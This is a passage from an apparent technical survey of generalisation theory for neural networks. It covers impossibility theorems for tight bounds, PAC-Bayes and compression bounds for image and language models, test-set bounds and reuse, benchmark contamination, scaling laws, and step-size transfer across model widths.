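Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely images, the network can label them in any way, and the training set contains 500 of them. The true labels are chosen at random. One algorithm happens to output the true labelling, so its error is zero. Another chooses at random among the labellings that fit the training set, so it gets about half of the other 500 images wrong, an error of about 25%. Both algorithms produce a random labelling that fits a random training set. Since $E$ depends only on the labelling and the training set, its values have the same distribution in both cases. If $E$ always gives the halfway value of 12.5%, it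 is wrong by about 12.5 percentage points each time, and no other choice of $E$ is reliably closer in both cases.

The theorem extends this to any class with a large VC dimension $d$ and at most $d/2$ training examples. No estimate can be reliably accurate to better than about 1/8. An estimate that is usually accurate for algorithms like the first one fails on about half of all combinations of a distribution and an algorithm that fits the data. Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers VC, Rademacher, norm, margin and sharpness bounds, and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, although they acknowledge that others may disagree. A validation set avoids the problem because it provides examples that are not in $S$.

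The theorem rules out a bound that is tight in general without any assumption about the algorithm or the data. It doesn't show that any particular bound is loose for SGD on photographs, because nearly all the labellings in the argument are meaningless and SGD does not choose at random among the functions that fit.

### Bounds that depend on the algorithm

An estimate that also takes the algorithm into account can be more accurate. For example, if an algorithm always outputs the same function, its training error is an accurate estimate of its population error. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns certain families of functions well, no bound for it can be tight for every distribution.

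Parities of three input bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, show why. Suppose an algorithm prefers parities that do not involve the first bit, and is trained on two examples, $(-1,-1,+1)$ and $(+1,-1,-1)$, both with label $-1$. The parities $x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ both fit these examples, so the algorithm chooses $x_2$. Its error is zero if the true rule is $x_2$, but 50% if the true rule is $x_1x_3$, because any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs. The algorithm and the training set are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error based on them must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one case.

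With more bits, an algorithm with this kind of preference can learn a family of $2^n$ parities from about $n$ examples, but the same ambiguity remains for parities outside the family. Gastpar and colleagues proved that, for deterministic algorithms and at least six examples, every estimate of the error is wrong by at least 25 percentage points on some distribution, with probability at least 32%. For a similar problem with 11 possible labels, the error is either 0 or about 91%, and every estimate can be wrong by about 45 points with probability above 40%, which is not much better than tossing a coin to decide whether learning succeeded.

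These theorems are broader than Nagarajan and Kolter's because they cover every kind of bound, not just those based on uniform convergence. Their relevance to ordinary networks is less clear. Gastpar and colleagues cite specially designed networks that learn a suitable family of parities with SGD, but standard networks struggle with parities on many bits. This theorem does not rule out a tight bound for a network that cannot learn such a family.

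In a follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked which preferences cause the problem. They considered algorithms that always choose from a preferred set of functions when one of them fits the data. If the set contains roughly $2^n$ functions that are almost uncorrelated with one another, every estimate is wrong by nearly 25 points or more with probability at least 16%, averaged over a suitable collection of distributions. They also proved that every class with a large VC dimension $d$ contains a preferred set that causes a similar failure, provided there are at most $\sqrt d/10$ examples, which is only 100 when $d$ is one million.

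Gastpar and colleagues also proved that a tight bound exists if removing several training examples barely changes an algorithm's loss on the distributions of interest. We can see why by setting some examples aside, training on the rest and measuring the error on those set aside. If the algorithm is stable, training on all the examples would give almost the same error. Unlike uniform stability, this condition does not have to hold for random labels. Gastpar and colleagues leave open whether a single property is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) likewise says the theory lacks a sharp boundary between the cases that stability can and cannot explain.

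### Assumptions about the algorithm and the data

Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to get a tight bound for an overparameterised network. One is to state which distributions the bound covers. The other is to assume enough about the algorithm to show that it cannot learn any of the families that would otherwise rule out a tight bound. They recommend concentrating on specific combinations of algorithm and distribution.

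The assumption also has to be strong enough to be useful. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, derived a bound on the gap for any algorithm that ignores the order of the training examples. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the model. It depends on the distribution through its Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly the distribution spreads over the possible examples. They also proved that, in general, the data needed for successful learning grows like the exponential of this entropy, which is $N$ if there are $N$ equally likely examples. The bound is therefore useful only when the training set is so large that many new examples repeat old ones. This may happen in a small table of categories, but two independent photographs are almost never identical.

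Existing bounds may also rely on unstated assumptions. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks on MNIST, using a method that is formally valid for any distribution. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the tightness of these bounds depends on an implicit assumption, such as that SGD on these images usually finds a flat minimum near its starting weights. That may well be true of MNIST, but it would have to be established again for each new network and dataset.

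## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds that give usable numbers

The class-size bounds in the previous section are vacuous for large networks because they impose the same penalty on every function the network could compute. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds penalise some functions less than others. Before looking at the data, we choose a prior, which gives each function a share of the total probability. The penalty for the trained network depends only on its share. Such bounds have given non-vacuous numbers for image networks since 2017 and for language models since 2024. But many of them apply to a compressed or randomised copy of a network instead of the network itself, and researchers disagree about how much they explain.

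### The cost of a description

Suppose we fix a code that describes functions as strings of bits, in which no description is the beginning of another. We can then give a function with a $C$-bit description a prior probability of $2^{-C}$, because these probabilities add up to at most 1. The proof for a whole class divided the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the functions. If each function gets $\delta\,2^{-C}$ instead, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

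$$\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 50,000 examples, a 10,000-bit description limits the gap to about 0.26, and a 1,000-bit description to about 0.08. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a function with a 1,000-bit description has the same bound even if a much larger network computes it.

If a function makes no training errors, reasoning similar to the counting argument for guess and check gives a tighter bound. The error is at most $1-e^{-c}$, where $c=(C\ln2+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. This is 13% when $C$ is 10,000 bits.

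We have to fix the code before seeing the training data, or we could assign a one-bit description to whatever network training produced. Fixing the code first also keeps the bound from being too small when the labels are random. There are $2^{50{,}000}$ ways to give 50,000 images one of two labels, and descriptions shorter than 49,980 bits can fit fewer than one in a million of them. A network that has memorised random labels therefore almost certainly needs about 50,000 bits, which gives a bound of 0.59 on its gap, above the true gap of 0.5.

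### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A compression bound needs weights with a finite description, so we have to round them. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid rounding by covering a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from a distribution $Q$ for every prediction. The prior $P$ is another distribution over the weights. We must fix $P$ in advance, but $Q$ can depend on the data in any way. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

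$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}\right].$$

David McAllester proved the first theorems of this kind in the late 1990s. In a standard later version, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(Q)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathrm{err}(Q)$ and $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(Q)$ are averages over weights drawn from $Q$. If $Q$ always gives the same function, and the prior probability of that function is $2^{-C}$, the divergence is $C\ln2$, so we get almost exactly the compression bound.

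Suppose the prior for one weight is normal with standard deviation 1, and $Q$ has the same mean but standard deviation $s$. The divergence is $\ln(1/s)-(1-s^2)/2$, which is 0 for $s=1$, 1.8 for $s=0.1$ and 4.1 for $s=0.01$. A weight therefore adds nothing to the penalty if its value can stay as uncertain as it was before training, which is why flat minima give better bounds.

The divergence adds up over all the weights, so even small contributions matter. An average of 0.1 for each of 1.6 million weights gives 160,000, and with 50,000 examples the bound would be about 96% even without training errors. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, ran into this problem after deriving an exact identity for each SGD step. For plain SGD with gradient $g_t$ and any comparison point $u$, it reads

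$$\eta\,g_t\cdot(\theta_t-u)=\tfrac12\|\theta_t-u\|^2-\tfrac12\|\theta_{t+1}-u\|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

The half squared distances are KL divergences between normal distributions with variance 1, so the identity measures progress in the same units as a PAC-Bayes penalty. It holds on any loss surface, but it describes optimisation, not generalisation. Balsubramani used the same framework to bound the generalisation gap, with a prior that treats all directions alike, but the bound was vacuous for large networks unless the curvature was nearly equal in every direction.

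Like sharpness, the divergence penalty depends on how the weights represent the function. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make the divergence arbitrarily large without changing the function. They proved that the bound stays valid with the smallest divergence over all such rescalings, and found an algorithm to compute it. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this typically halved the bounds and made some vacuous ones non-vacuous.

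### Numbers for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. The networks learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 55,000 training images from MNIST. After training a network with SGD, they adjusted the mean and variance of every weight to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which is valid because those weights do not depend on the data.

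For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits, which is roughly one bit for every 60 weights. The bound on the error was 16.1%, while the randomised network's test error was 3.4% and the original network's was 1.8%. A network with five times as many weights had a bound of 22.3%. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) derived their bounds using methods engineers already used to compress networks. They set all but 1.5% of LeNet-5's weights to zero, rounded the rest to 16 possible values, and encoded the result in 8.1 KiB. Since the network tolerated some noise in its weights, they could reduce its effective size to 6.23 KiB. On ImageNet, a compressed MobileNet had an effective size of 350 KiB. The bound on its error was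 96.5%, only just better than guessing among 1,000 classes, and Zhou and colleagues called their bounds "far from tight".

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues reduced the descriptions much further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They trained networks within a random subspace of the weights,

$$\theta=\theta_0+Az .$$

A computer can regenerate the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the random matrix $A$ from a fixed seed, so the description only has to specify the short vector $z$. For MNIST, this took 0.38 KB. For ImageNet, the method reduced the description to 46.3 KB, but the bound improved only to 94.1%. A description of that size adds at most about 32 percentage points to the training error, so the compressed network must have misclassified most of its training images. Stronger compression reduces this added penalty but tends to raise the training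 error, and on ImageNet the higher training error nearly cancelled the reduction in the penalty.

A better prior can make the bound much tighter. One way to build such a prior is to train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on its weights, and compute the bound on the rest of the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) used such priors for MNIST. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) does the same for CIFAR-10, using 60% or 70% of the training images for the prior. The table compares the bounds with measured errors.

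| Year | Network the bound covers | Data | Measured error | Bound | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Randomised, 471,000 weights | MNIST, two classes | 3.4% | 16.1% | 50% |
| 2018 | Pruned LeNet-5 with noise | MNIST | about 1% | 46% | 90% |
| 2018 | Pruned MobileNet with noise | ImageNet | about 40% | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| 2021 | Randomised, trained prior | MNIST | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | 90% |
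| 2022 | LeNet-5 in a random subspace | MNIST | about 1% | 11.6% | 90% |
| 2026 | Randomised ResNet-18, trained prior | CIFAR-10 | 11.3% | 14.0% | 90% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the average divergence was only 1.6, or just over two bits. The network had learned almost everything from the images that determined the prior, and the bound does not account for that stage. The remaining images served mainly as a test set.

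### Language models

Language models pose two further problems. Their loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero, and the tokens in a document are not independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues dealt with the first problem by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing. If the model gives a token probability $p$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the smoothed probability is

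$$(1-\alpha)\,p+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the loss cannot exceed 16.6 bits per token, and smoothing adds at most 1 bit. To deal with the second problem, they treated whole texts as the independent examples. This left fewer examples, so they needed a very short description of the model. They compressed GPT-2 small by training low-rank updates within a random subspace. Their best bound was about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing.

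Later in 2024, Lotfi and colleagues used a theorem about sequences to count each token as an example, even though it depends on earlier ones. Since there are far more tokens than documents, the models' descriptions could be longer, and the bounds covered models as large as LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights. But these bounds are on a different quantity, the average expected loss on the next token after contexts from the training text. The loss on new documents could be higher.

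Finzi and colleagues (2025) studied how such bounds change with model size in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. If a model has 20 training tokens per weight and a description of 4 bits per weight, the square root in the compression bound is about 0.26. Multiplying this by a loss range of about 16 bits gives a penalty of about 4 bits per token, whatever the model's size. Finzi and colleagues replaced most of the dependence on the range with a measure of how much the loss varies between tokens. Larger models have less of this variation and lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded, so the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks with scale.

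Compression bounds assume nothing about how people write. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026), by contrast, assumes that the probability of the next token is proportional to the product of two factors, one reflecting language patterns common to all documents and the other reflecting the context of the particular document. The paper proves how quickly a transformer's predictions approach the true probabilities as the number and length of the documents grow. The theorem applies to the transformer with the lowest training loss, which SGD may not find, and the paper acknowledges that its model of text is too simple to generate realistic documents. The result could help explain what makes text learnable, but it does not give a numerical bound for any existing model.

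### Fine-tuning and prompts

When we start from a pretrained model, the code only has to describe what changes. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to a method that trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. They first trained a teacher model without limiting the size of its update. They then trained a student to imitate it, using an update to each weight matrix controlled by only 16 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. If the student answers each of $n$ training prompts $k$ times, its average accuracy on new prompts is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than its training accuracy minus

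$$\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The factor in front allows for randomness in the answers. To handle it in the proof, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to each token's score and always chose the token with the highest total. With suitable noise, this gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer then depends only on the prompt, the model and noise that is independent of the model.

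The experiments tested a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the pretrained model's. In the first three areas, each with roughly 450,000 prompts, the student's description took fewer than 10,000 bits, which lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 7 or 8 points.

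These bounds do not cover the teacher, and they apply only to new prompts from the training distribution. They also require the pretrained model to be independent of the training prompts. Many of the prompts came from public datasets, so this condition would fail if the pretraining data included some of them.

The description can be even shorter if we change only the prompt. The model's weights then stay fixed, and the prior for a prompt is the probability that a language model assigns to its text. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports that Akinwande and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to obtain bounds within a few percentage points of the test error, but only with plenty of data. On a hate-speech classification task with 160 examples, Madras and colleagues obtained a bound of 46.8% for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", whose test error was 11.2%.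 A much longer prompt that they optimised only for accuracy had a vacuous bound and a test error of 14.1%.

### Bounds for an unmodified network

To avoid changing the network, Bazinet and colleagues used a simpler surrogate $h$ that has a good bound of its own. If $f$ is the network of interest, then

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\mathrm{err}(h)+\Pr[f(X)\ne h(X)],$$

because $f$ can only be wrong when $h$ is wrong or the two disagree. Estimating the disagreement requires new images but no labels. Their ResNet-18 had a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10. With a compressed surrogate the bound was 35.1%, and with a randomised one it was 28.1%. One reason for the difference is that if $h$ misclassifies an image that $f$ gets right, the image counts twice, once as an error and once as a disagreement. Bazinet and colleagues got their best bound, 17.4%, by training the surrogate on a random subset of the images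 and testing it on the rest, so that bound depends on a test set and not on compression.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, got closer to the measured error by using the network's internal representation. They divided the training set into five parts and trained a network $f_j$ on all but part $j$. For each image in that part, they found the training images with the most similar last-layer features and predicted the most common label among them. If $g_j$ is this nearest-neighbour classifier and $f$ is the network trained on all the data, then

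$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\mathrm{err}(g_j)+\Pr[g_j(X)\ne f_j(X)]+\Pr[f_j(X)\ne f(X)].$$

They estimated the first two terms on part $j$ and the third on unlabelled images, with an allowance for sampling error. For a ResNet-50, the bound was 12.4% on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 4.3%, and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, where the test error was 19.4%. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the bound was 99.3% and the test error was 37.1%.

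We could get a guarantee without the nearest-neighbour classifier. Since $f_j$ did not train on part $j$, we could measure its error there directly and use that in place of the first two terms, which would usually give a tighter bound. Göring and colleagues included the classifier to learn why the network generalises. In another experiment, they added a penalty that pushed apart the features of images from the same class. The networks still fitted nearly all of their training data, but test accuracy fell towards chance. This is evidence that similar features within a class help a network generalise, although the penalty applied to every hidden layer and may have had other effects.

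*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a generalisation bound for language models from the number of features a model uses. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal fixed both networks before drawing 70,000 new pieces of text. For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss was 7.4 bits per token and the bound was 14.8, compared with 15.6 for guessing. For Gemma-2B, the loss was 6.4 and the bound was 13.6, compared with 18.0 for guessing.

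Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fixed model would give a tighter bound. For GPT-2 Small, the allowance for sampling error would be less than 0.1 bits. They argue that their bound is still useful because it links generalisation to sparse features. But the bound includes a penalty for choosing which dictionary features to allow, and for GPT-2 Small the allowed set contained 24,399 of the 24,576 features. Counting the possible sets more accurately would cut the penalty from about 7 bits to about 1.5, but the link to sparsity would still be weak because the model uses nearly the whole dictionary.

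### Whether the bounds explain generalisation

A guarantee that a network generalises need not explain why it does. Compression bounds come closer to an explanation than a test set does, because they show that having a short description is enough to ensure a small generalisation gap. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, the bound does not depend on how we found the network, so it would be just as valid if we had found the same weights by guess and check. Compression bounds therefore don't explain why SGD finds networks with short descriptions, and Dziugaite and Roy listed the generalisation properties of SGD as work still to be done.

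Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the 2022 compression bounds, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds can account for benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models, and that none of these is unique to neural networks. A learner can combine a very flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple functions that fit the data, so it does not need a small class. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 whose coefficients are penalised more for higher powers of $x$. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but can also fit pure noise.

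Wilson's argument is a good answer to the puzzle raised by Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels. The ability to fit noise makes bounds based on the size of the function class vacuous, but it does not affect the penalty for a function with a short description. Some evidence also suggests that networks which generalise are easier to compress. Zhou and colleagues trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels. They could remove half the weights from every network with almost no loss, but as they removed more, training accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on more random labels.

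It is less clear that ordinary training has the soft preference Wilson describes. In his polynomial example, an explicit penalty creates that preference. The tightest compression bounds come from networks that researchers trained to have short descriptions, so they show that such solutions exist but not that SGD would find them. Liu and colleagues' networks reached good or bad solutions on the same images and labels depending on their starting weights, so SGD did not always find a good solution even though one existed.

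The existing bounds also leave much of the networks' performance unexplained. For CIFAR-10, the 2022 method bounded the error at about 58% with a prior independent of the training data, whereas ordinary networks have errors of around 5%. The method gives tighter bounds when the prior comes from pretraining or from part of the training set, but those bounds don't account for what the network learned at that stage. Shorter descriptions of accurate networks would narrow the gap between 58% and 5%. But to explain why training succeeds, theorists would also have to prove that SGD, from ordinary starting weights, tends to reach networks with short descriptions when the data allows it. Known results on implicit bias prove similar preferences only in simplified models.

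## Test sets and scaling laws as substitutes for a guarantee

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds put an upper limit on a network's error using mostly its training data. Testing the network on new examples is simpler, usually gives a much tighter guarantee, and requires no theory of training. But the guarantee depends on conditions that are easy to break, and researchers can't test a network before they train it. To forecast how well a large network will perform, they extrapolate from smaller ones. These forecasts can be very accurate, although no theorem guarantees that they will be.

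### The test-set bound

Suppose we train a classifier and then draw $n$ fresh examples to test it. If its population error is $p$, it gets each example wrong independently with probability $p$, so the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, whatever the classifier is. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, used this to derive an upper bound on the population error. If we observe $k$ mistakes, the bound is the largest error rate at which $k$ or fewer mistakes has probability at least $\delta$. The population error exceeds this bound only if the classifier makes unusually few mistakes on the test set, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

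A simpler but slightly looser version is Hoeffding's inequality for a single function:

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\le\text{test error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 10,000 test examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.012. Population error therefore exceeds test error by more than about 1.2 percentage points with probability at most 5%. The exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound when mistakes are rare. For 500 mistakes in 10,000 examples, it bounds population error at about 5.4%, compared with 6.2% from the formula.

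A classifier with failure rate $p$ makes no mistakes in $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$, which is below 5% once $p$ is more than about $3/n$. So after 1,000 trials without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million such trials. Langford warns against the common practice of reporting the test error plus or minus two standard deviations. With no observed mistakes, this gives an interval of zero width, as if the classifier were certain never to make a mistake.

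The ResNet-18 that Bazinet and colleagues studied had a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, and their best bound was 17.4%. The simple formula gives a bound of 7.0% from the 10,000 test images, if nobody used those images to choose the network. However, as *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* points out, a test-set bound does almost nothing to explain why a network generalises. It applies to one setting of the weights, so we have to test again whenever we retrain the network.

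### Choosing a network by its test score

The bound holds only if the test examples played no part in training and were drawn independently from the distribution on which people will use the network. It also requires that nobody use the test results to select the network. Langford describes the procedure as a game in which the learner must commit to a classifier before the verifier draws any examples.

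We can relax the last condition if we know in advance which networks we will compare. As with a class of functions, we divide $\delta$ by the number of networks, $k$. With 10,000 test examples, the allowance rises from 1.2 points for one network to 2.2 for a thousand and 2.9 for a million.

The allowance can be much larger when each result influences what the researcher tries next. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives it as up to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random between two classes. The best will get about 51.6% of 10,000 test examples right. But if we reverse the answers of every classifier that scores below 50% and then take a majority vote, the vote will get about 60% right. After the reversals, each classifier is right very slightly more than half the time on the test set, and the vote combines these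 small advantages. On new examples, the majority vote is still no better than chance.

Adding noise to the reported scores can limit this kind of overfitting. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a method that does this. With it, the number of questions researchers can safely ask grows roughly with the square of the test set's size, rather than only in proportion to the size, as it does with exact scores.

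### What happened to reused test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had been using to test models for almost ten years. They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the original ones and paid online workers to check the labels.

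Every model did worse on the new images, losing 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, well below the 95% confidence interval for its original score (82.5% to 83.2%).

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. The first was that the new test set was unlucky, but with 10,000 images, bad luck would rarely account for more than one or two points. The second was that researchers had overfitted the old test set by tuning their models on it. In that case, the later and more heavily tuned models should have lost the most. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. A method that predates the era of deep networks also lost 11 points on ImageNet.

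The remaining explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Small differences in how people filtered the photographs could therefore change accuracy by several times the margin the bound allows. The bound is still correct, because it covers only the distribution that produced the test set, but even researchers who tried to reproduce that distribution did not manage to.

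Reusing a test set did much less harm in itself than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants repeatedly check their progress against the same hidden data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One reason may be that models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models agreed with each other far more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and proved that such agreement reduces overfitting.

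Suppose two networks are both right or both wrong on all but 2% of images. An unlucky test set then affects both almost equally. With 10,000 images, the difference between their test errors has a standard deviation of only about 0.14 percentage points. For two networks with 25% error that made mistakes independently, it would be 0.61. This helps explain why rankings are more reliable than scores. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the work on similarity, argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets. Rankings are useful for choosing a model, but we can't use them to work out how often the chosen model will fail.

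### Test questions in the training data

Tests of language models often break the condition that test examples must be fresh, because the models train on huge amounts of web text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions get into the training data. A crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Developers may also fine-tune on similar questions, or deliberately include the test questions to get a higher score. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases and translations.

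Leaked test questions can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares fine-tuned copies of a language model with 7 billion weights. One copy was trained on about 15,000 clean examples, and a second on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks, or about 1,200 leaked questions. The leak raised the average score on those benchmarks from 42.5% to 53.3%. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, but on another competition it did not change. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, had a higher average than the contaminated copy but scored lower on two of the six benchmarks.

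This experiment used deliberate contamination, so it doesn't show how much leaks inflate the scores of released models. That is hard to measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method works reliably across different kinds of contamination, model access and training stages. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) audited several models and found suspicious gains in many of them, to varying degrees. Two models with the same score may therefore deserve different amounts of trust.

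Hardt suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that they are all equally well prepared. This makes the ranking fairer, but it tests modified models, so it does not provide a bound for the originals. Writing new questions after training makes the test fresh again, but the questions still have to resemble what users will ask, and the rebuilt image test sets showed how hard it is to match a distribution.

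### Forecasting the loss of a larger model

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts the loss of larger ones. Hestness and colleagues reported such laws in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues did so for language models in 2020. One simple form is

$$L(C)=L_\infty+a\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the loss on held-out data, $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. Similar formulas relate the loss to the number of weights and the amount of data.

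Suppose the removable part of the loss is 2.00, 1.78 and 1.59 after 1, 10 and 100 units of computation. Each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.89, so $\alpha$ is about 0.05. If the pattern continues, the removable loss will be about 1.26 after 10,000 units. The formula also predicts that halving the removable loss takes about a million times as much computation. Forecasts like these help developers decide how to divide computing power between a larger model and more text.

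Scaling laws work best for averages over many examples, and within one family of architectures. According to Simon and colleagues, most other measurable quantities in a network follow no simple law, or at least none that anyone has found. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary on their work, describes the view that a loss curve is the sum of many small jumps, with the model abruptly learning one ability at each jump. If so, we could forecast the loss accurately and still not know when the model will acquire any particular ability.

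Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent, but there are several candidate explanations. Suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, and that the $k$-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If a model with capacity $N$ learns the $N$ most common skills, the loss from those it has not learned is proportional to

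$$\sum_{k>N}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

which is a power law. Another explanation uses geometry. If the inputs lie near a $d$-dimensional surface, halving the distance between neighbouring training examples takes about $2^d$ times as many examples. The error then falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent proportional to $1/d$.

Both explanations produce a power law, so finding one in an experiment doesn't tell us which is right. A better test would be to measure the skills or the dimension in a dataset and calculate the exponent before training. Simon and colleagues report recent progress towards this, but no theory can do it reliably across realistic settings, and the exponent may also depend on the architecture and optimiser. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that success would be impressive because a single number has to reflect everything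 about the data, the architecture and the training algorithm. Without such a theory, we can't calculate in advance where a fitted curve will stop predicting accurately.

### Carrying a step size over to a larger model

Small runs are a poor guide to large ones if the large ones use badly chosen settings. The best step size usually falls as a network gets wider, and training a very large model many times to find it would cost too much. The maximal update parametrisation, which theorists developed to preserve feature learning in infinitely wide networks, solves much of this problem.

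A hidden unit receives $n$ inputs of typical size 1. Its random starting weights have size about $1/\sqrt n$. Because their signs differ, the terms partly cancel, and the weighted sum has size about 1. An Adam step with step size $\eta$ changes each weight by about $\eta$. Each change has the sign that pushes the sum in the desired direction, so together they shift it by about $n\eta$. With $\eta=0.001$, the shift is about 0.26 in a network of width 256 but about 8 in one of width 8,192, which is much larger than the original sum.

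The remedy is to make the step size for hidden layers proportional to $1/n$. A step size of 0.001 at width 256 then becomes about 0.00003 at width 8,192, and the shift is the same in both networks. The first layer does not need this correction because the number of inputs to the network does not depend on its width. The output weights start at a size of about $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. In general, each layer's step size has the form

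$$\eta=\eta_0\,n^{c}.$$

The exponent $c$ comes from theory, and practitioners find $\eta_0$ by tuning a small model. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 on transformers of different widths. With the usual parametrisation, the best step size fell as width increased, but with the maximal update parametrisation it stayed almost constant.

The theory describes what happens as width goes to infinity, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. How well it works depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as the network grows. Recent work suggests that a few properties of the weight matrices settle early and largely determine the best step size. Researchers have extended the method to depth, but other ways of enlarging a model still need work. The method doesn't predict $\eta_0$ or how well the large model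 will perform.

### A mechanics of learning

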